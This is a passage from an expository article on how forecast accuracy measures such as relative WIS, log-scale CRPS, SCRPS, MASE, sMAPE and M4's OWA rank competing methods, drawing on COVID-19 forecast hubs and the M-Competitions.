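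The choice of quantiles matters too. Ebrahim and colleagues used a scaled pinball loss in their 2026 tests of TimesFM-3, but only at nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the only ones the model provides. Such a score can't be used to check a forecast of the demand a shop will see one day in a hundred, while M5's outer quantiles could.

The forecasting library AutoGluon offers a weighted quantile loss, which divides the summed pinball losses of all the series by the sum of their absolute actual values. Its documentation correctly calls this measure scale-dependent, because dividing every series' loss by the same total still lets series with large values dominate.

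The US Hub used a relative WIS. For each pair of models, it divided one model's average WIS by the other's, using only the targets that both had forecast. A model's score was the geometric mean of its ratios, divided by the geometric mean for a baseline model. The baseline used the previous week's deaths as its median and based its uncertainty on past weekly changes.

Comparing models in pairs accounts for missing forecasts. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of combined COVID-19 forecasts, explains that WIS values tend to be lower when there are few infections, so a model that forecast mainly in quiet periods would look better on a plain average. Comparing two models only on the dates for which both made forecasts removes this advantage.

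Cramer and colleagues applied the measure to 28 models over 79 weeks. The Hub's ensemble, which combined the teams' forecasts, had a relative WIS of 0.61, so its error was 39% below the baseline's. Eighteen models beat the baseline, and the worst of the 28 had a relative WIS of 3.17.

This ratio has no unit, but it doesn't give the states equal weight. If every model forecasts everything, and each model's ratios include its ratio of 1 with itself, the other models cancel and the relative WIS is the model's average WIS divided by the baseline's. Large states dominate both averages. Cramer and colleagues also calculated a separate ratio for each state, which avoids this problem. The ensemble's ratio was 0.4 in New York and 0.9 in Vermont.

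Dividing by a baseline's score also weakens the reward for honesty, because the baseline's score depends on the outcome, as a benchmark's error does. *Weighted scoring rules*, a documentation page for the scoringrules software library, notes that weights that depend on the outcome make a proper score improper. Suppose the baseline gives the intermittent product a 20% chance of a sale. Its CRPS is 0.2 on a day without sales and 3.2 on a day with sales. If forecasters are scored by the ratio for a single day, one who believes the chance is 40% can lower the expected ratio from 2.63 to 0.60 by saying 4% instead.

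The incentive shrinks when the analyst averages many scores before dividing, since no single outcome then changes the divisor much. Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, acknowledge that such ratios are strictly speaking improper but describe the practice as established and largely unproblematic. That seems right for the Hub's thousands of forecasts per model, but not for a ratio based on only a few. The method remains in use. *EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting disease from wastewater, uses a relative WIS with ARIMA, a standard statistical model, as the baseline.

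### Scoring on the log scale

Bosse and colleagues propose taking logarithms of both the forecasts and the outcomes before computing the CRPS or the WIS. For a point forecast, the score is then the absolute value of the log accuracy ratio, so the method gives a scale-free measure of relative error for probabilistic forecasts.

Their main argument for the log scale is that epidemics grow exponentially. Suppose one forecaster puts the weekly growth rate 0.1 too low and another puts it 0.1 too high. After four weeks, the first forecaster's absolute error is about a third smaller than the second's, because the ratio of the two errors is e^(−0.4), or about 0.67. On the log scale both errors are 0.4, which is 0.1 for each of the four weeks.

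They tested the idea on forecasts of cases and deaths from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, using seven models, 32 locations and 92 weeks from March 2021 to December 2022. On the original scale, the ensemble's WIS rose almost in proportion to the size of the forecast. Their fitted curve for cases two weeks ahead implies a WIS about 3200 times as high when the median forecast is 100,000 as when it is 10. On the log scale, the two scores differed by a factor of only about 2, and small forecasts scored slightly worse.

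For any single forecast, the two scales ranked the models in much the same order. When Bosse and colleagues averaged scores over dates and places, the rankings differed considerably, especially at longer horizons. The Hub's ensemble stayed first on both scales. Among the case forecasts, a model called ILM-EKF did better on the log scale because its overshooting counted for less. The baseline did worse because it often gave a substantial probability to zero cases, and zero is very far from even a modest number of cases on that scale.

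Models that kept predicting a rise after a peak had passed generally received the largest penalties on the original scale. The log scale shifted the penalties toward models that missed the start of a new wave, when numbers were still low. A health official who wants early warning would have good reason to prefer the log-scale ranking.

Seven models are not many, and Bosse and colleagues tidied the data first. They dropped about 13% of the observations as anomalies, along with a few wildly wrong forecasts that would otherwise have dominated the averages. They say that an ordinary evaluation should keep such forecasts. The study is good evidence that the scale changes rankings, but it can't show which ranking serves the public better. (Johannes Bracher, who had defended the extra weight on large states, is an author of this paper too. It recommends log scores as a complement to the original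 ones.)

Computing the CRPS on the logarithms of forecasts and outcomes still rewards honest probabilities, because the same transformation, fixed in advance, applies to both. Taking the logarithm of the CRPS afterward can instead reward forecasters for understating their uncertainty. In a simulation where the true spread was 1, forecasters scored this way did best by reporting a spread of 0.9.

The method's drawback is its handling of zeros. Bosse and colleagues added 1 to every forecast and outcome, and found that the choice of constant determines how much weight each location gets in the average. When they added 0.001 instead, the smallest locations had the most influence, while a very large constant brought back the pattern seen on the original scale.

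### Calm and volatile periods

Scale can distort a comparison even within one series measured in constant units. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, point out that the CRPS gives more weight to periods when the outcome is harder to predict. They call a score locally scale invariant if a small error in the forecast's centre or spread, equal to a given fraction of the true spread, gets the same expected penalty whether the true spread is large or small.

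The logarithmic score has this property. It is the logarithm of the probability, or probability density, that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, with the sign reversed here so that lower scores are better. The table shows the expected penalty for stating twice the true standard deviation when the outcomes follow a normal distribution.

| Score | Calm period, standard deviation 0.1 | Volatile period, standard deviation 1 |
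|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.009 | 0.092 |
| Logarithmic score | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| Scaled CRPS | 0.137 | 0.137 |

The same relative error adds ten times as much to the CRPS in the volatile period. A model that is slightly better in volatile periods can therefore score better overall than one that is much better in calm periods.

The logarithmic score also solves the problem of units. Recording a series in hundreds instead of single units adds the same constant to every forecaster's score, so the differences between their scores don't change.

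But the logarithmic score needs a full distribution, which the Hub's 23 quantiles don't supply, and it penalises rare failures very heavily. The penalty is infinite if a forecast gave the outcome zero probability. The organisers of FluSight, an American influenza forecasting challenge, capped the penalty at 10, which made the score improper.

The logarithmic score also doesn't account for how close a forecast came. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. The first has a mean of 60 and a wide spread, and the second has a mean of 80 and a narrower spread. The first gets a slightly better logarithmic score (9.37 against 9.69, where lower is better) because its upper tail is heavier. The second gets a better WIS (87.8 against 103.9, where lower is again better). If the count is hospital beds, the second forecast would have led to better preparation, since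 its 0.95 quantile was 128 beds and the first forecast's was 118.

Bolin and Wallin's own proposal is the scaled CRPS, or SCRPS. With the sign reversed again, it is

SCRPS = E|X − y| / E|X − X′| + ½ ln E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast distribution and E denotes an average over such draws. The first term divides the error by the spread that the forecaster stated. On its own, it would reward absurdly wide forecasts, so the second term charges for width. The sum is proper, even though the divisor comes from the forecast itself.

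In 500 simulated series with changing volatility, the SCRPS identified the correct model about as often as the logarithmic score did, and the CRPS considerably less often. Bolin and Wallin also modelled the number of pedestrians on 227 street segments in Stockholm. Leaving out the roughly 20 segments with the highest expected counts halved the average CRPS but had much less effect on the SCRPS.

The SCRPS has its own drawbacks. It can't score a point forecast, which has no spread to divide by, and it fails when all the simulated outcomes in a forecast are equal. Bosse and colleagues add that it has no simple interpretation. It can also weight forecasts wrongly. Bolin and Wallin give the example of disease cases by county, where removing the effect of scale would make each person in a small county count for more than each person in a large one.

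*Fast and robust cross-validation-based scoring rule inference for spatial statistics* (2024) examines a root score that depends less on scale than the CRPS does but is not fully scale-invariant. *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) extends the idea of local scale invariance to forecasts of extremes.

### Ranks instead of returns in M6

M6 avoided units by changing the question. Instead of forecasting prices, entrants gave the probabilities that each asset's return would fall in each of five classes, from the lowest fifth of the 100 assets to the highest. The organisers used the ranked probability score. *The theory of proper scoring rules*, another page of the scoringrules documentation, defines it as the sum over the classes of the squared difference between two cumulative totals, the forecast probability of that class or a lower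 one and what actually happened, counted as 0 or 1. (M6 used the average over the five classes, which doesn't affect rankings.)

An entrant who gives every class a 20% chance scores 0.4 if the asset lands in the middle class and 1.2 if it lands in the top one. The CRPS does the same calculation over the range of possible outcomes, so it has the outcome's unit. The class-based score has no unit because classes have none, and it is proper.

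But ranks discard the size of the returns. An asset that gained 4% could be the lowest in the top class, which puts it in the same class as one that gained 60% and a different class from one that gained 3.9%. An investor would care far more about the difference between 60% and 4% than the difference between 4% and 3.9%.

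## Whether one measure can be generally accepted

Every measure described so far, from the RMSE to M6's ranked probability score, works for some series and users but fails for others. Forecasters have kept looking for one they could all accept. A shared measure would let readers compare results across papers and competitions, and stop researchers from picking whichever measure makes their own method look best.

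The most direct argument over whether one measure can be generally accepted took place in 1992, in the commentaries printed with Armstrong and Collopy's reply. Patrick Thompson joked that the M-Competition had been replaced by a new competition over "what is the best way to keep score?" He thought opinions were converging, because Armstrong and Collopy, Fildes, and he had all settled on relative error, although they averaged it in different ways and disagreed even more about how far the results could be generalised.

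### What an error leaves out

Robert Winkler, who had taken part in the M-Competition, and Allan Murphy, an atmospheric scientist, argued in *On seeking a best performance measure or a best forecasting method* that the search for a single best measure was "doomed to failure". They wrote that all the evidence about a method's past performance lies in the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, meaning how often each forecast occurred with each outcome. An error is only the difference between a forecast and its outcome, so it leaves out some of this evidence.

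In an example of what can get lost, two methods, J and K, forecast a repair firm's daily call-outs. These four days are typical of many.

| Actual call-outs | Forecast of J | Error of J | Forecast of K | Error of K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 20 | −10 |
| 10 | 20 | −10 | 0 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 | −10 |
| 30 | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The methods tie on the MAE, MSE, MAPE and MASE. But J's forecast never changes, so it can't help the firm decide when to call in extra staff. K's can, because the day is always busy when K forecasts 40 and always quiet when it forecasts 0. K's forecasts are too extreme, but the firm can correct them by reading 0 as 10 and 40 as 30, which halves K's MAE to 5. A correction like this wouldn't help J, because the average outcome after a forecast of 20 is already 20. In Winkler and Murphy's terms, only J is well calibrated and only K discriminates between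 outcomes.

Equal scores can therefore occur despite a difference that matters, but this doesn't mean a competition can do without a score. Anyone choosing between J and K must still weigh calibration against discrimination. Winkler and Murphy accepted that choosing a single method involves such trade-offs, though they preferred to combine several. Their approach is also hard to apply to a competition. Pooling forecasts and outcomes from unlike series would mix units such as tonnes and museum visitors, so the analyst has to remove scale first. Keeping the series separate leaves very little data. The M-Competition produced at most 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes per method on each series.

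### The case for fewer measures

Armstrong and Collopy replied that the main purpose of statistics is to communicate, which requires simplification. In three years of work on rule-based forecasting, which combines methods according to the features of a series, they had made about 500 runs and millions of forecasts. With six error measures, they had several thousand summary statistics to compare, and they doubted that a richer set would have improved their decisions. They also cited a 1966 experiment by Dudycha and Naylor, in which people predicted less well after receiving information about an additional, less important variable.

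Armstrong and Collopy also worried that people with many measures to choose from will look at the ones that confirm what they already believe. They said this had happened in the 1983 commentary on the M-Competition, where the researchers who ran the competition used different measures to support their positions. Gardner and Winkler likewise each relied on a different measure when they argued over combining forecasts. Armstrong and Collopy proposed that researchers choose their measures in advance and justify the choice.

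The evidence for information overload is weak. The 1966 experiment studied people making predictions from two variables, which is quite different from researchers reading a table of results, and Armstrong and Collopy called the value of extra information an empirical question. Selective reading is a more serious problem, but researchers can avoid it by committing to their measures in advance, and they can commit to three as easily as to one. Armstrong and Collopy had recommended three, each for a different task, though Chris Chatfield found even that "somewhat overly complicated".

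Dennis Ahlburg examined 17 papers from his own field, population forecasting. Ten used the MAPE, four the RMSE, three the root mean square percentage error and three Theil's U, with some papers using more than one. None of them justified the choice, so a reader can't tell whether the researchers picked the measure before or after seeing the results.

Ahlburg agreed that no single measure suits most situations, but called this conclusion "perhaps too pessimistic", because the 1992 studies had at least ruled out some popular measures. Agreeing on which measures to rule out should have been easier than agreeing on one to use, but it also proved difficult. Ahlburg thought that the MAPE had done better in Armstrong and Collopy's tests than they acknowledged, while Fildes rejected it on statistical grounds. The convergence on relative error did not last either. In *Commentaries on "Generalizing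 about univariate forecasting methods"* (Armstrong, Koehler and colleagues, 1998), Anne Koehler criticised the measures in a follow-up study by Fildes and others as of limited value. Eight years later, she and Hyndman listed the GMRAE and the MdRAE among the measures that break down on ordinary data.

### Three questions in one dispute

Much of the disagreement comes from running together three questions:

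- Does the measure give a meaningful number on every series?
- Does it penalise errors in line with what they cost the user?
- Would another reasonable measure put the methods in a different order?

Hyndman and Koehler were mainly concerned with whether measures are defined, while Gardner, in defending squared errors, was mainly concerned with costs. A measure can do well on one criterion and badly on another, so a survey that applies several is likely to find trade-offs. Makridakis and Hibon found such trade-offs in *Evaluating Accuracy (or Error) Measures*, a 1995 working paper that judged all the major measures by two statistical and two user-oriented criteria. They concluded that every measure is unique and none is superior to all the others.

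They favoured the sMAPE and the MSE for reporting the results of a particular method. For comparing a method with a benchmark, they proposed subtracting the method's MAPE from that of Naive 2, a naive forecast adjusted for seasonality. In the running example, the ordinary naive forecast has a MAPE of 7.7%. With that forecast as the benchmark, Q scores 0.6 percentage points and P scores −15.3. Subtracting avoids the infinite ratios that arise when a benchmark is exactly right. But it ranks methods in the same order as the MAPE, since every method's MAPE is subtracted from the same number, and it has the same problem with low actual values.

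Surveys of accuracy measures tend to end by recommending a measure that the surveyor proposed. Makridakis's survey backed the sMAPE, which he had proposed two years earlier. Chen and colleagues accepted in 2017 that no single measure is best, but still proposed a new one, UMBRAE.

### A standard that is always defined

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler proposed scaled errors as the standard because the alternatives often gave infinite or undefined values. Scaled errors have this problem much less often, but no formula can remove it completely.

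Suppose a product has never sold and sells nothing over the forecast horizon. One method forecasts 1 unit a day and another forecasts 1000. A scale-free measure must stay the same when the history, the actual values and the forecasts are all multiplied by 1000. Here the history and the actual values are zero, so the multiplication only turns the forecast of 1 into a forecast of 1000. Any scale-free measure that is defined on this series must therefore give both forecasts the same score. The sMAPE is 200% for both, while the MASE is undefined.

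The same reasoning applies to products with perfectly steady sales if the measure, like the MASE, is also unaffected by adding a constant to the series. If a product has always sold 10 units a day and continues to do so, subtracting 10 from both sales and forecasts gives the previous case, so forecasts of 11 and 1010 can't receive different scores. Their percentage errors do differ, at 10% and 10,000%, but only because percentage errors depend on where zero lies.

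One option is to use a divisor based on other series, such as the average value of the whole dataset. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that dividing every error by the same average leaves the errors as unequal relative to one another as they were before. They consider it more robust to compare the methods directly, by computing each method's RMSE or MAE on a series and keeping only the ranks. The forecast of 1 then beats the forecast of 1000, as it should. However, a method can win by being slightly better on every series but one, even if it is disastrously worse on that one.

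The MASE fails on series with completely flat histories, which are unusual in monthly economic data but common in the daily sales of single shops. An organiser who adopts it as a standard will still need a rule for those series.

### A standard that matches everyone's costs

No single measure can identify the cheaper method for every user, because the costs of errors differ between users. In the running example, P is cheaper for a shop where errors cost the same on L and S, but Q is cheaper for a shop where they cost far more on S. Both shops have the same forecasts and outcomes, so a measure computed from these alone will rank the same method first for both, and that ranking will be wrong for one of them.

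*The future of forecasting competitions* (2021) advises organisers to score the usefulness of forecasts directly where they can, instead of using an error measure. For a supply chain, it suggests the cost of holding stock and the service level, meaning how reliably the firm meets demand. Stephen Taylor described a similar practice in finance in 1992. He wrote that researchers there paid little attention to the choice of error measure, but usually backed any serious claim with an evaluation of what the forecasts would mean for people in the market.

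Judging forecasts by their usefulness can give different results from judging them by accuracy. Hewamalage and colleagues cite a 2021 study of the M5 data by Spiliotis and others, in which simple methods could outperform sophisticated machine-learning models when the aim was to manage stock. They also mention air quality, where warning people about dangerous peaks matters more than accuracy on ordinary days, and wind power, where grid operators most need to foresee large, rapid changes in output.

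A score based on stock costs depends on prices, delivery times and ordering rules, which differ between firms. Fildes and Makridakis's 1988 objection that people use any one forecast for many purposes also applies here. Scoring by stock costs therefore suits a company testing methods on its own products, but not a competition meant to draw conclusions about forecasting in general. Such a competition has to use a measure that matches nobody's costs exactly, which is acceptable if other measures would have produced much the same ranking.

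### How far rankings agree

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues compared methods' average ranks under percentage, relative and scaled measures, and concluded that the choice of measure matters little. Hewamalage and colleagues summarise the study as finding that, in large samples, the same methods dominate most consistently under a wide variety of measures.

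Arithmetic guarantees some agreement of this kind. On any one series, the MAE, the relative MAE and the MASE differ only by a divisor that is the same for every method, so they rank the methods identically. In the running example, P ranks first on L and Q ranks first on S under every measure. If the organisers average those ranks, P and Q tie at 1.5 whichever measure they use. All the reversals in the example came from averaging scores, which forces the organisers to weigh L against S. A finding about average ranks is therefore reassuring for competitions that rank methods series by series, but much less so for one like M5, which averaged scores.

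Comparing absolute with squared errors is a more demanding test, since these can disagree even on one series. *QuitoBench* (2026), a benchmark of forecasting models, ranked its models by MAE and by MSE on 232,200 separate forecasting tasks. Kendall's tau, the share of model pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.723, so the two measures agreed on about 86% of pairs. Most of the disagreements evened out in the averages, where the same model came first and the same three came last under both measures, though those in between moved by up to three places.

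Other comparisons found less agreement:

- *Beyond MSE* (2026) tested models on irregular series, whose observations arrive at uneven intervals. It replaced the MSE with a measure called CSE, meant to reflect accuracy over continuous time and not only at the moments of observation. Some pairs of models changed places on five of eight datasets, and the winner changed on two. One model, GraFITi, won three datasets by MSE and only one by CSE, though it had the best average rank either way.
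- *A framework for evaluating epidemic forecasts* scored six methods on how well they predicted the peak of an epidemic in one region. Even the MAPE and the sMAPE ranked them differently. One method came first on most measures, but the order of the rest was unclear.

The epidemic comparison used few forecasts, and disagreement between measures is expected in small samples. Armstrong and Collopy's measures, for example, agreed much better on 90 series than on 18. Sample size is less likely to explain the results on irregular series. CSE was designed to capture something the MSE misses, so a change in the ranking may mean that CSE works.

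*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* scored 25 methods by both the RMSSE and the MASE on a panel of 1887 customers of a marketplace for technical field services. The table shows five of the methods.

| Method | Mean RMSSE | Rank | Mean MASE | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepAR | 0.806 | 1 | 0.932 | 4 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.831 | 3 | 0.926 | 1 |
| Croston | 0.876 | 13 | 1.031 | 17 |
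| Chronos-Bolt | 0.880 | 15 | 0.980 | 9 |
| Prophet | 1.231 | 25 | 1.426 | 25 |

The rank correlation between the two columns over all 25 methods is about 0.90. The winner changes, but only because the leading methods are nearly level on the MASE. (DeepAR also needs more history than some customers have, so its averages leave out about a tenth of the forecasts.)

The rankings depended far more on what the methods had to forecast than on the error measure. The company's own method takes the figure for the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum. It came second of 19 at forecasting the market total, but seventeenth of the same 19 at forecasting individual customers over the same periods. Switching the error measure for the total to the RMSSE moved it only from second to first. For intermittent demand, when the researchers scored prediction intervals instead of point forecasts,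 the new ranking had a correlation of 0.02 with the old one.

The MASE and the RMSSE are similar, so this panel can't show that the choice of measure is unimportant in general. Taken with the other studies, though, it suggests that a firm with plenty of data would get a similar shortlist of methods under most sensible measures. The choice could still affect who wins a competition that awards prizes for narrow margins.

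### Choosing by the kind of data

Hewamalage and colleagues drew up a checklist rather than recommend a universal measure because, in their experience, it is next to impossible to scale errors in a way that works for every kind of series. They advise analysts to look at the data first and avoid measures that would fail on it. Where all the series have similar scales, they recommend the plain RMSE or MAE. For other cases, their main advice is as follows.

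| Feature of the data | Safer choices | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stable values well above zero | Almost any measure | A naive benchmark does badly if the series swings up and down every period, which flatters relative errors |
| Seasonal peaks | Total absolute error divided by total actual values; scaled errors with a seasonal benchmark | Percentage errors play down misses at the peaks |
| Trends and random walks | MASE, RMSSE | Dividing by an average level that the series has left behind |
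| Sudden changes of level | Relative errors, if the benchmark is about as accurate as the method | Scaled errors take their divisor from the old pattern |
| Many zeros | RMSE, RMSSE | Absolute errors reward forecasts of zero, and percentage errors are undefined |
| Outliers | Squared errors if the outliers matter; medians or geometric means if they are a nuisance | Hiding the errors that matter, or letting a few freak values decide the result |

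Electricity demand illustrates the warning about seasonal peaks. If demand is 1000 megawatts in the evening and 50 at night, misses of 200 and 10 megawatts are both 20% errors, but only the evening miss could leave the grid short of power.

The checklist works best for an analyst with one fairly uniform dataset. Even a single series can have two of these features. A slow-moving product that suddenly becomes popular has many zeros, which favours the RMSSE, and a change of level, which counts against it. A competition like M4, with 100,000 series, includes most of the features in the table. Its organisers could use a different measure for each group of series, but they would then need to combine the results to name a winner. The checklist also does not consider costs, as Hewamalage and colleagues acknowledge.

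### Disagreement in recent work

Cerqueira, Roque and Soares (2025) write in *ModelRadar* that there is still no consensus on the best metric, although most metrics rank the same model first when the sample is large enough. They are more concerned about averaging, which hides the conditions under which a method fails. In their comparison of 24 methods, a neural network called NHITS did best overall, but it beat the classical methods only when forecasting more than one step ahead. Exponential smoothing and Theta handled anomalies better. Their criticism is close to Winkler and Murphy's objection to single-number measures, but their remedy, keeping one measure and reporting it separately for different conditions, is easier to apply.

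*Horizon-Aware Forecasting of Hypertension Prevalence and Mean Total Cholesterol in Chinese Men* likewise states that "no single metric captures every aspect of forecast quality", and it bases its main ranking on the RMSE, MAE and MASE together. Since the MAE and the MASE rank methods identically on any one series with a given history, this ranking in effect counts absolute errors twice and squared errors once.

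Hewamalage and colleagues believe that the lack of an accepted standard has seriously held back machine-learning research on forecasting, because newcomers can't tell which methods work. But the mistakes they describe would be mistakes under almost any standard. Researchers compute the MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, leave out simple benchmarks, or optimize only their own method for the measure used in the comparison. Hyndman, Armstrong and Winkler could have agreed to reject all papers with these mistakes without agreeing on which measure to use instead, which is roughly the kind of progress Ahlburg had hoped for.

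## Reporting several measures at once in competitions

Without an agreed standard, competition organisers can publish several measures and let readers pick the one that suits them. Makridakis and colleagues did this in 1982, writing that the right measure "obviously depends upon the situation involved and the person making the choice". They saw no point in looking for a winner, and compared forecasting methods to cars and hi-fis, which people with different needs buy for different reasons.

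Armstrong and Lusk explain that the 1982 report contained little interpretation, partly to keep it unbiased but mainly because its nine authors could not agree on what the results meant. Many of the authors had a vested interest in particular methods.

### Five measures in 1982

The five measures were the MAPE, the MSE, the median absolute percentage error, average ranking and Percentage Better. For average ranking, the organisers ranked the methods on each series, with 1 for the most accurate, and averaged each method's ranks over the series. Percentage Better, which Armstrong and Collopy later called Percent Better, showed how often each of four reference methods beat each of the others. The organisers chose those four because an earlier study had published the same comparisons, so readers could check whether the old results still held.

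The best method depended on the measure. The Bayesian method did best on the MSE, but Gardner, in his commentary, named Rudolf Lewandowski's method as the best on the median percentage error for the sample of 111 series. Gardner had criticised the average of six methods for its performance on the MSE and the median, but it beat all six of its components on the MAPE and on average rank.

The measures also differed in how much they depended on the sample of series. The Automatic AEP method had one of the best MSEs on all 1001 series and one of the worst on the subset of 111, while its results on the other four measures were more consistent. Similarly, Gardner found that Brown's version of exponential smoothing had a lower MSE than Holt's on the 1001 series and a higher one on the 111, while Holt's had the lower median percentage error on both. A reader who saw only the MSE table for all 1001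 series would have had no reason to doubt Automatic AEP's accuracy. The best argument for publishing several measures is that readers can see when a result appears on only one of them and needs further checking.

Extra measures calculated over a whole collection don't show how accuracy varies with the type of series, though. On the 1001 series, Makridakis and colleagues compared the average rank of simple exponential smoothing, after seasonal adjustment, with those of four other methods. The largest gap was 0.09 of a place, and only a gap above 0.23 would have been statistically significant at the 1% level. But on the yearly series alone, three of the four were more than a full place ahead of it. MAPEs also varied with the type of series. Lewandowski's method had a MAPE of 13.7% on data from firms and 18.2% on national economic data, while a method by Emanuel Parzen had 18.4% and 11.2%. Someone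 choosing between these two methods would learn more from one measure on the relevant kind of data than from five measures on the whole collection.

The organisers computed most of their measures for every category, but the output ran to many thousands of pages, so they published a summary. Armstrong and Lusk collected seven reviewers' ratings of the report, including their own, and most of the criticism was that it was hard to follow.

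M3 also reported several measures, but a different set. Egrioglu and Fildes (2020), in *A Note on the Robustness of Performance of Methods and Rankings*, list its five measures as the sMAPE, the median symmetric percentage error, the median relative absolute error, average ranking and Percentage Better. M3 dropped the MSE, after the dispute over averaging it across unlike series, and added a relative measure.

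### How M4 merged two measures into one

M4 offered €27,000 in prizes, so it needed a rule for naming winners. According to the University of Nicosia's *M4 competition* page, a single criterion decided the ranking of point forecasts, the overall weighted average or OWA, but the organisers also published the two measures from which they calculated it. They computed the OWA in four steps:

1. Calculate each method's sMAPE and MASE on each series.
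2. Average each measure over all 100,000 series.
3. Divide each average by the corresponding average for Naive 2.
4. Take the mean of the two ratios.

As a formula,

OWA = ½ × (sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2).

*Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) describes how Naive 2 adjusts the naive forecast for seasonality. A statistical test first checks whether the series is seasonal. If it is, the method divides out the seasonal pattern, repeats the last adjusted value, and multiplies the pattern back in.

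In the running example, the benchmark is the ordinary naive forecast instead of Naive 2, and it has an sMAPE of 7.03% and a MASE of 0.625. P's ratios to the benchmark are 2.68 for sMAPE and 1.8 for MASE, which gives an OWA of 2.24. Q's ratios are 0.97 and 1, which gives an OWA of 0.98. Q does better than P on the OWA and on both of its components.

A lower OWA is better, and 1 means a method did as well as Naive 2 overall. The winner was Slawek Smyl of Uber, whose method combined exponential smoothing with a neural network. Codesota, a website that tracks benchmark results, gives his OWA as 0.821, 17.9% below Naive 2's, though it wrongly labels higher values as better.

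*A Multi-Factor Analysis of Forecasting Methods* (Agathangelou, Trihinas and Katakis, 2020) compares the ten best entries with a stronger benchmark, Comb, which averages three exponential smoothing methods. The table shows six of these entries and their ranks among the ten.

| Entry | Gain over Comb, sMAPE | Rank, sMAPE | Gain over Comb, OWA | Rank, OWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 9.4% | 1 | 8.6% | 1 |
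| Montero-Manso and others | 6.6% | 3 | 6.7% | 2 |
| Pawlikowski and others | 5.7% | 5 | 6.3% | 3 |
| Jaganathan and Prakash | 6.8% | 2 | 6.2% | 4 |
| Fiorucci and Louzada | 5.7% | 4 | 6.1% | 5 |
| Doornik, Castle and Hendry | 5.0% | 7 | 3.7% | 9 |

The OWA gives the sMAPE and the MASE about equal weight, so an entry that gained less on the OWA than on the sMAPE must have gained even less on the MASE. Doornik, Castle and Hendry's entry gained only a little over 2% on the MASE. Smyl was far enough ahead to come first whichever measure was used, but second place depended on the measure.

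Egrioglu and Fildes's note gives the organisers' reasons for combining the measures. The sMAPE and the MASE had a correlation of about 0.90 but could still rank methods differently, so the organisers needed a way to decide the final order. They also considered the OWA "more indicative and robust" than typical relative measures, because they divided by the benchmark's score only once, after averaging over the whole collection. A single benchmark forecast with zero error therefore couldn't produce an infinite ratio.

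### What the two halves reward

Gneiting had warned against scoring one set of forecasts by two measures that reward different forecasts, and the OWA does this. The MASE rewards the median of the possible outcomes. The sMAPE usually rewards something close to it. For the market stall that will sell between 10 and 50 kilograms of cherries, the best forecast is 30 by the MASE and about 30.5 by the sMAPE. (The slight upward push fits Castle and colleagues' complaint that the sMAPE favours forecasts that are too high.)

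The gap can be much larger when the outcomes are far apart. For example, a new product might have a 45% chance of selling 10 units, a 15% chance of selling 50 and a 40% chance of selling 200.

| Forecast | Expected sMAPE | Expected MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 82 |
| 50 | 108% | 78 |
| 200 | 99% | 108 |

A forecast of 10 gives the lowest sMAPE, while a forecast of 50 gives the lowest MAE and therefore the lowest MASE. To minimize the OWA, an entrant has to know how much weight each measure carries, which depends on Naive 2's average scores. Entrants can't know those scores until the competition ends, but they can estimate them from past data. The objection is sound in principle but probably made little difference in M4, where 95% of the series were yearly, quarterly or monthly and the uncertainty was usually closer to that in the cherry example than to that in the new product example.

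A more practical difficulty is that the two halves weight the series differently. Castle and colleagues approximated the naive forecast's one-step-ahead score on three kinds of series.

| Behaviour of the series | Expected MASE | Expected sMAPE |
|---|---|---|
| Fluctuates around a fixed level | 1 | Depends on the size of the fluctuations relative to the level |
| Changes by random amounts around a steady average | 1 | Falls as the history gets longer |
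| Changes by random percentages around a steady average | Rises roughly in proportion to the length of the history | Hardly depends on the length |

For example, if a series grows by exactly 5% a year, the naive forecast for next year has an sMAPE of 4.9% however long the history is. Its MASE is 1.6 with 21 past values and 3.2 with 61, because the longer history includes smaller early increases, which lower the average change that MASE divides by. The MASE half of the OWA therefore gives extra weight to series with long records of steady percentage growth, which is hard to justify as a deliberate choice.

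The benchmark can also affect the order of close entries. Suppose entry A has an sMAPE of 10% and a MASE of 1.6, and entry B has 11% and 1.45. If Naive 2 has an sMAPE of 20% and a MASE of 2, B wins by 0.638 to 0.650. If Naive 2's sMAPE is 12% instead, A wins by 0.817 to 0.821. The geometric mean of the two ratios would have avoided this, for the same reason that it does when averaging relative errors over series.

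### Other summaries of the M4 forecasts

Egrioglu and Fildes recalculated the results for the top ten entries in several ways. They replaced the averages over series with medians, counted how often each entry forecast the direction of change correctly, and counted the series on which each entry had the lowest sMAPE of the ten.

| Entry | Rank by official OWA | Rank by OWA from medians | Rank by direction | Rank by first places |
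|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smyl | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Montero-Manso and others | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Pawlikowski and others | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Doornik, Castle and Hendry | 9 | 9 | 2 | 4 |
| Pedregal and others | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Egrioglu and Fildes emphasise that the winner changes when methods are ranked by medians, but the two leading median scores, 0.8037 and 0.8048, are practically tied. Smyl's clear lead on the averages disappears on the medians, which suggests that he gained most on the series with large errors and was about level with his closest rival on a typical one. Egrioglu and Fildes consider the average unsuitable because the errors are so skewed. But if large errors do the most harm, skewness is not a reason to reject the average, since the median would hide Smyl's gains on those series.

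The direction results are close too. Smyl predicted the direction correctly 55.8% of the time, and Doornik, Castle and Hendry, who came ninth on the official criterion, did so 55.2% of the time. Still, an investor who cares mainly about whether a series will rise or fall would have reason to look at the ninth-placed entry.

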